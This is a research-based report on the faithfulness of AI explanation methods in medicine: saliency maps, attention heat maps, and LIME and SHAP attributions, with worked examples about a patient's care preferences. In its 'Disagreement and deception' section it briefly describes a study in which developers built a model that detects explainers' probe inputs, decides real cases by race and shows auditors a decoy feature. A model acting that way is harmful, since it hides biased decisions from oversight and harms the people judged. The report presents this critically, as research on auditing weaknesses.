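The most damaging comparison was with a baseline that didn't use a network. The researchers averaged all the expert markings from past patients into a single picture and used it as the "explanation" for every new patient. This picture scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia, and only one of the eight methods, XRAI, did significantly better. A map can therefore often highlight a plausible area because pneumonia tends to occur in certain parts of the lung, even if the map reveals little about the patient or the network.

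XRAI then failed the scrambling test in both collections. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if the map from the scrambled network was less like the original than the maps of two randomly chosen patients were like each other. Their results differ from the earlier ones, even though Adebayo was a co-author of both papers:

| Method | Photographs, digits and clothing (2018) | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
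|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |

Grad-CAM has the best record here, but a hospital choosing a method by its test results would need to know which images and pass mark the testers used.

The researchers also trained the same type of network twice on the same data and compared the two sets of maps. For pneumothorax, the maps' structural similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, where 1 means identical. The outlines from two networks trained to outline the condition had a similarity of 0.976. All eight methods failed at least one of the study's four criteria, which were accuracy of location, sensitivity to scrambling, agreement between networks of the same design, and agreement between networks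 of different designs.

Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led a study comparing seven saliency methods with radiologists, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and reported in Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Three others then outlined the same findings to establish how closely experts' outlines match each other. The team tested the saliency methods against this benchmark.

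Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24 per cent lower than the radiologists'. The hottest point on its map was also 29 per cent less likely than a radiologist's chosen point to fall inside the outline. The gap was widest for findings with small or complicated shapes. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76 per cent lower. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, and its maps were more accurate when the network was more confident.

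The network was excellent at detecting pacemakers, tubes and other devices, with an area under the curve of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the saliency map's hottest point fell on the device in only 36 per cent of images, while the radiologists' points did so in more than 90 per cent. The map's 14-by-14 grid may be too coarse to pick out a thin tube. Or the network may have been detecting something that tends to accompany tubes, in which case the map correctly showed a fault in the network.

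Saporta's team acknowledged that comparisons with experts cannot show which of these is true. Arun and colleagues gave a similar example, in which a chest tube is good evidence of a pneumothorax but much of the tube lies outside the area that experts mark. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful map would score badly against the experts' markings. Agreement with a radiologist is evidence that a map is plausible, but it is evidence that the map is faithful only if the network reasons like a radiologist, which the map was supposed to show.

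### Retinal scans

The same problem affects the most favourable of the medical tests. In *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (2021), Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues trained 30 networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina and active age-related macular degeneration in cross-sectional scans. They compared saliency maps from 14 methods with lesions that specialists had marked on 81 photographs and 52 scans.

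The type of network and the choice of method both significantly affected the match. Guided Backprop did consistently well, and for diabetic retinopathy, it and SmoothGrad significantly outperformed all the other methods. In an altered-input check, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked patches of each image with random noise and measured how fast the network's score for disease fell, then did the same with the areas the specialists had marked. They concluded that Guided Backprop is a suitable starting point for explaining decisions about retinal images.

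The method that agreed best with eye specialists is also one whose highlights hardly changed when researchers scrambled the network in 2018. These findings may be compatible, because many signs of diabetic retinopathy are small spots with sharp borders, and a method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight them whether or not the network used them. The comparison also somewhat overstated every method's agreement with the specialists, because the researchers adjusted the spread of each method's highlights to match the specialists' markings as closely as possible. The noise test is better evidence of faithfulness because it measures the network's response rather than agreement with specialists.

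### Newer networks

Grad-CAM is not much more precise on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network, 50 from each of three collections, without knowing which model had produced them. He judged that 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion and that none pointed accurately to its core.

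A transformer is a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and combines them using attention weights. Developers can display those weights as a heat map without calculating a gradient, although a large attention weight need not mean a large effect on the output. Some transformer maps pass the scrambling test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the 2018 procedure on a transformer built for patch-by-patch interpretation and reports that the maps changed considerably when the parameters were randomised. The result is encouraging for that design, but it is weak evidence about a transformer that a hospital might buy, because the network classified ordinary images and its designers had made interpretability a goal from the start.

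Saliency maps are harder to use with vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in words, because a map traces back a single score and a model that writes a report produces a score for every word. *Grad-CAM* applied its method to image captions and to questions about pictures in 2016, so the calculation is possible. But someone has to choose which word or phrase of the report to explain, and the maps for "fluid" and "urgent" might be quite different.

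### Exposing a shortcut

Saliency maps have had successes, for example in research on COVID-19 detection. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that diagnosed the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way to find out what they based their diagnoses on.

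In the training data, the 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore label every training image correctly by using any consistent difference between the two sources. When the researchers tested their networks on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

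They then used saliency maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the area around the shoulders and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The two sources differed in the style of these letters and in how patients were positioned.

The researchers then tested these suspicions by editing X-rays. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of an image raised the predicted odds. The researchers also trained a separate network to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. This network altered the haziness of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but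 it often added or removed the letters too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

The Spanish data had shown that something was wrong, and the maps helped the researchers find out what. Testing at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut that still works there, and the researchers found some that did. They also used edited images, which provide stronger evidence than the maps.

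### Many images and one patient

A fairly unreliable saliency map can still help a developer find a fault. Suppose a network relies on the letters in every X-ray, but the map highlights them only 30 per cent of the time and highlights an arbitrary area the rest of the time. Across 500 X-rays, the map would highlight the letters about 150 times, far too often to be a coincidence. The developer could then edit the letters to confirm that the network relies on them.

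Leon's doctor has only one X-ray and one map. If the network relies on the letters, there is a 70 per cent chance that the map will highlight something else, possibly his lungs. She can't look for a pattern across a series of images, and she is unlikely to have the time or the software to edit his X-ray and run the network again. Saporta's team similarly accepted that saliency methods had helped people develop and understand models in general, but judged them not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

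Looking at more images helps only if a method's errors differ from image to image. If a method traces edges in every image, 500 maps will all have the same error, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the network relies on the ribs. This is a good reason to run the scrambling test before using a method, even just to look for faults in the network.

An individual explanation can also depend on which network a hospital installed. Ayhan and colleagues compared five networks of the same design with almost equal accuracy. On one photograph, the maps for two networks highlighted a pale patch, a recognised sign of diabetic retinopathy, and the maps for the other three did not. All five gave the correct diagnosis. The maps may be faithful, since networks with different parameters can use different evidence, but a patient who asked why the system had diagnosed him would get different answers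 from different networks.

### Location, property and preference

Even a perfectly faithful map gives only a location and does not identify which property of that location the network used. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVIDx, a widely available set of COVID-19 X-rays, and found that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. A network could use either difference to separate them. Since sharpness is a property of the whole image, a map for such a network might well be red over the lungs, which contain plenty of fine detail, and a doctor would find that reassuring. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can also determine a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, so red over the chest might reflect that too. Some developers now look for these problems in the data before training a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality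 Control of Chest Radiographs*, for example, offers automated checks for this purpose.

Value judgements are harder still to find on a map, and for gradient methods it is possible to show why. Suppose developers train the fluid network with the kind of weighted penalty described earlier for strokes, so that each case of fluid counts *w* times. If *p* is the true probability of fluid, the weighting multiplies the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by *w*. Networks of this kind usually calculate their score *S* as the logarithm of the odds, so:

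*S* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + log *w*

The last term is the same for every X-ray, so changing a pixel has no effect on it and its gradient is zero. A developer could turn a network with *w* = 1 into one with *w* = 9 by adding log 9 to a single parameter at the very end. As in the stroke example, a patient's output would rise from 0.18 to 0.66, but his gradient map and his Grad-CAM map would be exactly the same as before. (Retraining the network from scratch with the new weight would probably change the maps somewhat, but not in a way that anyone could read as a nine.)

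Adebayo and colleagues call an explanation method invariant to a change in the model or the data if the change leaves its explanation unaltered. They argue that people can safely reject a method for a task that requires the explanation to reflect that change. A gradient map is invariant to the relative weight of a missed case and a false alarm, so by this standard it is the wrong tool for discovering that weight, however well it finds fluid.

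An X-ray doesn't show what the patient wants. Leon's X-ray shows his lungs, ribs and perhaps a tube, but not his wish to spend his remaining time at home. A doctor could give a vision-language model both the X-ray and a note about Leon's brother, and the note might affect the model's advice. But a saliency map covers only the pixels of the image, so it wouldn't show the note's effect.

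## Do attention weights show what a clinical model relied on?

Doctors' notes can record what a patient wants. Many models that process these notes use attention, a step that calculates how much each word contributes to the next computation. Developers often display the resulting attention weights as a heat map, with the highest-weighted words in the strongest colour. Suppose Leon is in hospital with pneumonia and his record contains the note "Patient refuses ventilation", meaning he does not want a machine to breathe for him. If the heat map shows "refuses" in dark red, his doctor might conclude that the model took his refusal into account.

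### Scores, softmax and weighted sum

The model first converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The attention step then gives each word a score, using parameters learned in training, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight(*t*) = exp(score(*t*)) / the sum of exp(score) over all words

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The model multiplies each word's vector by its weight, adds the results and calculates its output from the total. Real models use hundreds of numbers per vector, but the table below uses one to keep the arithmetic short. A positive number favours ventilation and a negative number counts against it.

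| Word | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| refuses | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | −2 | −1.330 |
| ventilation | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 |

The total is about −1.09. The model converts this into a probability of recommending ventilation, 1 / (1 + exp(1.09)), which is about 0.25.

An attention weight only scales a word's vector, and the heat map does not display that vector. The 0.665 can therefore seem to mean that "refuses" accounted for two-thirds of the decision when it does not show this. People treat the weights as an explanation because they resemble percentages and because the model uses them to calculate its output, whereas a gradient map comes from a separate procedure.

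### The tests of Jain and Wallace

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading of the weights on film reviews, news articles and other texts, including discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The hospital tasks included predicting whether a summary carried the diagnosis code for diabetes and telling acute from chronic anaemia. The summaries averaged about 2,000 words. Most of the models were BiLSTMs, networks that process a text in both directions and pass information from word to word.

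The researchers first checked whether attention ranked words in the same order as two other measures of importance: the gradient, and the change in output when they deleted each word. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation with gradients was 0.40 to 0.42 for diabetes and 0.46 to 0.47 for anaemia. At a tau of 0.4, two rankings put about 70 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a simpler model, whose word vectors held no information about neighbouring words, the correlations were between 0.75 and 0.77.

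In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. Shuffling often made little difference to the output, even when a single word had a very large weight, and the search often found a radically different pattern. They concluded that a heat map cannot show that a model made its prediction because of the highlighted words.

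A likely reason is that the network has already mixed information between words. If it has spread information about Leon's refusal across the whole note, the three words might have values of −1.1, −1.2 and −1.0. Any set of attention weights then gives a total between −1.2 and −1.0, and a probability between 0.23 and 0.27. The refusal still determines the advice, but moving weight from one word to another barely changes the probability.

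Diabetes was a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling changed the output considerably, probably because a few words in the summary were very strong evidence.

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the tests on models that predicted readmission, death within a year, surgical complications and other outcomes. Attention improved the predictions, raising the area under the curve for death within a year from 0.74 to 0.83, but the average correlation between the attention weights and gradients was only 0.24 to 0.49. When the researchers replaced the learned weights with ones derived from a logistic regression, a simple model with one coefficient per word, the area fell only to 0.80. The logistic regression on its own scored 0.82, so a hospital could have had almost the same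 accuracy from a model with readable coefficients.

### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but thought the substitutions proved less than they seemed to. A trained model calculates its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead found new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a set of weights can be an explanation without being the only one. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged both points as limitations.

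The reply tested whether the models performed worse without learned attention weights. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes. For one set of news articles it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights in that model could reveal little about attention in models that depend on it.

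Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the original model's attention weights to a much simpler network that handled each word in isolation. For diabetes, this network had an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.753 with the original model's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful.

Finally, they trained complete models to match the original's predictions using attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This was harder than altering one text at a time, but it worked. One such model for diabetes had the same F1 as the original, 0.775, with substantially different weights. When the simple network used weights from a model of this kind, its F1 on diabetes was only 0.503, but on anaemia it did as well as with the original weights.

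The two papers are largely compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a high weight on a word does not mean the output depended on that weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights are not arbitrary, so they are a reasonable way to find words worth checking. But a word can be useful to a second network without having determined the first one's output. The specially trained models also don't show what the installed system Leon is asking about relied on, because another system with the same outputs may reach them differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves caution anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

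### Layers and heads in transformers

The models in that dispute had a single attention step. A transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads, and every head calculates its own weights between words. One version of Google's medical model MedGemma has 34 layers, which would mean 272 sets of weights at eight heads per layer. One head might put most of its weight on "refuses" while another puts almost none there, and averaging their weights can hide which head affected the output.

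After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other words, so a high weight on "ventilation" in layer 20 may reflect the refusal. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions two further problems with raw weights. A large weight on a tiny vector contributes little, and some changes to the weights don't affect the result. If a note has far more words than each vector has numbers, infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same total.

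Some methods try to correct for this by combining the weights from successive layers, as attention rollout does, or by multiplying each weight by its gradient, so that weights with little influence on the output count for less. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tested the gradient approach in 2019 by removing words and recording how soon the decision flipped. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), weights combined with gradients predicted the important words better than weights alone.

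### Tissue slides

A digital image of a tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, so software usually cuts it into patches and uses attention to weight the patches instead of words. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse et al., 2018) proposed this approach and suggested that the weights could identify the key patches. Heat maps have since become a common way to check these models and look for new signs of disease in tissue. But *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have barely investigated whether the maps are valid.

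Many checks are small or informal. In *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett's esophagus pathology*, one pathologist reviewed heat maps from five models on the same four slides. The maps highlighted only some of the diagnostically important tissue, and they differed between models. In *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images*, two pathologists assessed the maps without knowing the predictions or the patients' outcomes. This design was better, but the pathologists gave no numerical scores.

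*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends comparing attention maps with regions experts marked, and testing whether the maps are stable across scanners, stains and hospitals. These checks could expose a model that relies on a quirk of one scanner. But as with saliency maps, agreement with an expert shows only that a map is plausible.

Learned attention may not be the best design for pointing to the right tissue. *Beyond accuracy* (Keshvarikhojasteh, Aubreville and colleagues, 2025) measured the reliability of several designs on three collections of slides with marked regions, and a model that simply averages across patches did best. In *xMIL*, Hense et al. (2024) used a different method, which traces the output back through the network and separates evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. On four collections of real slides, this method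 was more faithful than earlier explanation methods, especially for models that predict a tumour's biomarkers.

### Health records

Attention has done better in recent tests on health records. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanation methods on models that used diagnosis codes and laboratory results to predict death, length of stay or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a more recent version of the intensive-care database. In an altered-input check, the researchers removed the inputs that each method ranked as relevant and, separately, those it ranked as irrelevant.

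The Chefer method, which weights attention maps by their gradients, performed best. It beat Integrated Gradients in four of six comparisons and each of the other methods in at least five, and it ran about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. The study did not test raw attention weights, so its results do not show that an ordinary attention heat map reveals what a model relied on.

*CVTA* (2026) presents a model for measurements taken at irregular intervals and tests its raw attention weights. Setting the weights of the three least-attended variables to zero had almost no effect on the model's errors, which the paper takes as evidence that the weights are faithful. For that model, a low weight seems to be a good sign that a variable did not matter.

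### Chest X-rays

The results for vision-language models are much worse. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked several of these models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart was enlarged. They divided each image into a grid, usually 16 by 16, covered one square at a time with grey, and measured how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. If attention were faithful, covering the squares with the highest attention weights would tend to cause the largest shifts.

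The correlation between attention and these shifts ranged from −0.050 to −0.168 for three versions of MedGemma and was −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. It was 0.137 for LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, but 99.1 per cent of that model's answers were the same without the image, so there was little for a heat map to explain. On a second collection of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were positive, at 0.053 to 0.061. All these correlations are too close to zero for a doctor to use the heat map to find the squares that mattered.

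The most extensive fine-tuning made MedGemma's attention match the radiologists more often. The highest-weighted point fell inside a radiologist's outline in 7.2 per cent of images with the original model and 42.9 per cent with the fine-tuned one. But this version had the correlation of −0.168, the worst of the three, so its heat maps had become more plausible without becoming more faithful.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also fault the vision-language models because no method put more than 22 per cent of its highlighting inside the outlines. This is weaker evidence, since Grad-CAM put only about 21 per cent inside the outlines for one of the ordinary X-ray classifiers used for comparison.

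The way researchers cover part of an image can also affect the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, found that explanation methods did about as well as random masking when a fixed shade replaced the covered areas. The methods differed more clearly when the researchers blocked attention to those areas and left the image intact. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and found no positive correlation with any of them, which makes it less likely that the grey squares caused their result.

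### For or against ventilation

Suppose the value of "refuses" in Leon's note were 2 instead of −2. The probability of recommending ventilation would rise from 0.25 to 0.83, but the attention weights, and therefore the heat map, would stay the same. A real model could make this kind of error. If doctors in the training data mostly recorded refusals by very sick patients, many of whom later changed their minds, the model might learn to treat "refuses" as a sign that a patient needs ventilation.

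The weight also does not show how large the effect is. If "refuses" had a value of −0.1, it would still have two-thirds of the weight, but the probability would be 0.54, compared with 0.56 if its value were zero.

Transformers have the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that last-layer attention and attention rollout are not tied to any particular output, so Leon's doctor would see the same map whether she asked why the system might recommend ventilation or why it might not. A method like xMIL can separate evidence for ventilation from evidence against it, but Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symb-xMIL* that heat maps do not explain how a model combines evidence from different regions. This matters for Leon too, because his refusal might count only when ventilation would probably fail.

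Refusals are also negations, which attention may represent poorly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a general language model that was instructed not to use a particular word. When the model was most likely to use the word, average attention to "do not" was 0.006 whether or not it did. Average attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model avoided it and 0.011 when it used it. These are averages over many heads and layers, so they may hide a head that made the difference, but many heat maps use similar averages. Leon's doctor would learn more by changing the note to "Patient accepts ventilation" and running the system again.

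## Can feature attribution measure the weight given to a patient's preference?

A hospital could avoid the trouble with refusals in free text by recording Leon's wish as a separate input, set to 1 if he prefers comfort care and 0 otherwise. Feature attribution would then give that input a signed score, on the same scale as the scores for his age and illness. If his preference scored −0.3 and the severity of his pneumonia scored +0.3, his doctor might conclude that the system had given them equal weight in opposite directions. Whether she would be right depends on how the software calculates the scores. Two methods, LIME and SHAP, dominate in practice, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

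### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave much like a simple linear formula among patients who closely resemble each other.

To explain Leon's result, the software describes him as a list of simple features, such as "has heart disease" or "prefers comfort care". It makes thousands of altered copies of him by switching off random features, and runs each copy through the model. Each copy gets a weight that depends on how closely it resembles the real Leon:

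weight = exp(−*D*² / *σ*²)

Here *D* is the distance between the copy and Leon, and *σ* sets how wide the neighbourhood of close copies is. The software then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, with the closest copies counting most, and limits the number of features so that a person can read it. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

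The method works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. Its weakness is the linear formula. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even for cases close to the patient's, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The software can at least measure how well the formula fits the copies and report that to the user.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* describes SHAP as by far the most widely adopted attribution method in the medical literature. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this patient and its output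 for a baseline, such as an average patient.

The software starts from the baseline and replaces its values with the patient's own, one input at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. The change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so the method averages over every possible order. For input *i*, the result is:

score(*i*) = the sum over *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

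*M* is the number of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is its size. *f*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have the patient's values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change that *i* then makes. With 20 inputs, each input has 524,288 such groups, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

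The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its baseline output. They are also consistent, meaning that an input's score does not fall if developers change the model so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has both properties and also gives missing inputs a score of zero. This is an advantage over LIME, which can violate the first two properties under its usual settings.

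The proof leaves the choice of baseline open. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a study of septic shock, used 100 patients drawn at random from its training data as the baseline. A sample from another hospital would give different scores for the same patient and model.

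### Two models with the same scores

An invented example shows how much a SHAP score can leave out. Two systems, F and G, each use two inputs to rate how strongly they recommend intensive treatment for pneumonia. Severity, *s*, is 1 for a severe case and 0 for a mild one, and preference, *q*, is 1 if the patient prefers comfort care and 0 otherwise.

F = 0.2 + 0.6 × *s* × (1 − *q*)

G = 0.5 + 0.3 × *s* − 0.3 × *q*

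| Patient | Output of F | Output of G |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, does not prefer comfort care | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Severe, does not prefer comfort care | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mild, prefers comfort care | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Severe, prefers comfort care (Leon) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The baseline is the patient in the top row. In F, changing severity first raises the output from 0.2 to 0.8, and adding the preference then returns it to 0.2. In the other order, neither change affects the output. Averaging the two orders gives scores of +0.3 for severity and −0.3 for preference. In G, severity always adds 0.3 and preference always subtracts 0.3, so the scores are the same as in F.

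In F, a preference for comfort care cancels the whole effect of severity, and it does nothing in a mild case. In G, it lowers the output by the same 0.3 for every patient. If both hospitals recommend intensive treatment above a threshold of 0.4, G would recommend it for Leon against his wish, and F would not. His doctor could see from the outputs that the systems disagree about him, but she could not tell from the attribution score of −0.3 that his wish was decisive in F and too weak to change the recommendation in G.

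If the baseline is instead the second row, a severe case without the preference, Leon differs from it only in his wish. SHAP then assigns zero to severity and the whole difference in output to preference, −0.6 in F and −0.3 in G. This baseline fits Leon's question better because he wants to know what difference his wish made. But the calculation is then just a comparison of two runs of the model, which his doctor could do without SHAP.

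Developers more often use a group of past patients as the baseline, which makes the score also depend on how common the preference is. For a linear model like G, Lundberg and Lee show that the score is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value, provided the inputs are independent. On a general ward where 10 per cent of patients prefer comfort care, Leon's preference scores −0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.27. On a palliative ward where 90 per cent do, it scores −0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = −0.03. His preference therefore appears nine times as important on the general ward, although G subtracts 0.3 for it on both.

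### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result, so the case against SHAP does not depend only on F and G, which a sceptic could call toys chosen to make it look bad. They asked whether a user can tell from attribution scores how a model would respond to a small change in one input.

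The theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline and which, when a model simply adds a separate term for each input, score each input on its own term alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. It also assumes that the input can take many values, that some baseline patients fall outside the range of small changes, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are. (F and G have only yes-or-no inputs, so they illustrate the problem but are not instances of the theorem.)

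Suppose a model's only input is the strength of a patient's preference for comfort care, from 0 to 10, and Leon's is 8. Attribution scores must add up to the model's output for a patient minus its average output for the baseline patients, so Leon's single score is that whole difference. If developers change the model's outputs for patients with a strength below 5, the average changes and so does Leon's score, even though the model responds to him and patients like him exactly as before. Similarly, two models can give Leon identical scores even if one's output rises as his preference gets stronger and the other's falls.

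Therefore, no rule for reading the scores is reliable across all such models. A doctor might, for example, take a negative score to mean that a stronger wish would lower the output. Her rule's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right about models where a stronger wish does lower the output, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of being right about the other models. The theorem implies that the two add up to at most 1, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

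This result describes the worst case, and the methods may work better on a hospital's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, none of them medical. They checked whether the scores showed which way the output would move and whether it would move much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they focus on the model's behavior near the case in question, but they also failed on the images.

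A Shapley value of zero does not establish that a feature has no effect. In F, if the baseline patient is a mild case who also prefers comfort care, Leon's preference scores zero, although removing it would raise his output from 0.2 to 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

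They recommend deciding exactly which question to answer, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. This can take many runs. In their example with ten inputs, detecting small effects reliably takes about 20,000. For a yes-or-no preference, two runs are enough to show how it affected the model's output for Leon.

### Disagreement and deception

LIME gives yet another result for F. If each altered feature halves a copy's weight, the best linear fit gives Leon's preference −0.4 and severity +0.2. So his doctor could see −0.3, −0.4 or −0.6 for the same preference in the same model without any mistake in the arithmetic, because each number measures something slightly different.

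Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple people. LIME and a version of SHAP, however, agreed closely on photographs. When the researchers showed users conflicting explanations, the users relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do in 86 per cent of responses.

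*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gave developers a way to control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a model. This may reduce users' confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, Integrated Gradients, starting from the same mild case as SHAP, also gives −0.3 for Leon's preference in F, but the two results together are no more informative than either alone.

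Developers can also produce misleading scores on purpose. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by building a model that detected the artificial cases. It classified real defendants entirely by race and artificial ones by an irrelevant decoy. The decoy replaced race as the top-ranked input for every defendant under LIME and for 84 per cent under SHAP.

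Few hospitals are likely to encounter a fraud of this kind, but models that weren't built to deceive also have to process artificial cases. If LIME switches off Leon's kidney failure and leaves everything else in his record, the model receives a record that combines healthy kidneys with the laboratory results of someone who needs dialysis. Nobody trained the model on such patients, yet its output for them affects the explanation of Leon's case.

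### Stability in clinical models

Medical data make this worse because many inputs overlap. If two measurements carry nearly the same information, one model may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate model mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across models.

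The effect appears in real clinical data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) trained many versions of a model on resampled data from the Framingham heart study. SHAP ranked systolic and diastolic blood pressure as the two most important inputs in one version and at the bottom in some others. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier findings that models of similar overall accuracy can also give the same person risk predictions different enough to change the clinical decision.

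A preference for comfort care would probably correlate with age, frailty and previous hospital stays. One version of a system might respond to the recorded preference, while another responded to frailty and hardly used the preference. The two versions would give most patients the same advice, but they would give very different advice to a frail man who wanted every possible treatment.

One remedy is to average the scores over many models. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes software that does this and adds confidence intervals. The average is a good guide to which inputs tend to help prediction. But Leon is asking about the one model his hospital installed, and an average over 50 others could show an influence that his wish did not have in that model.

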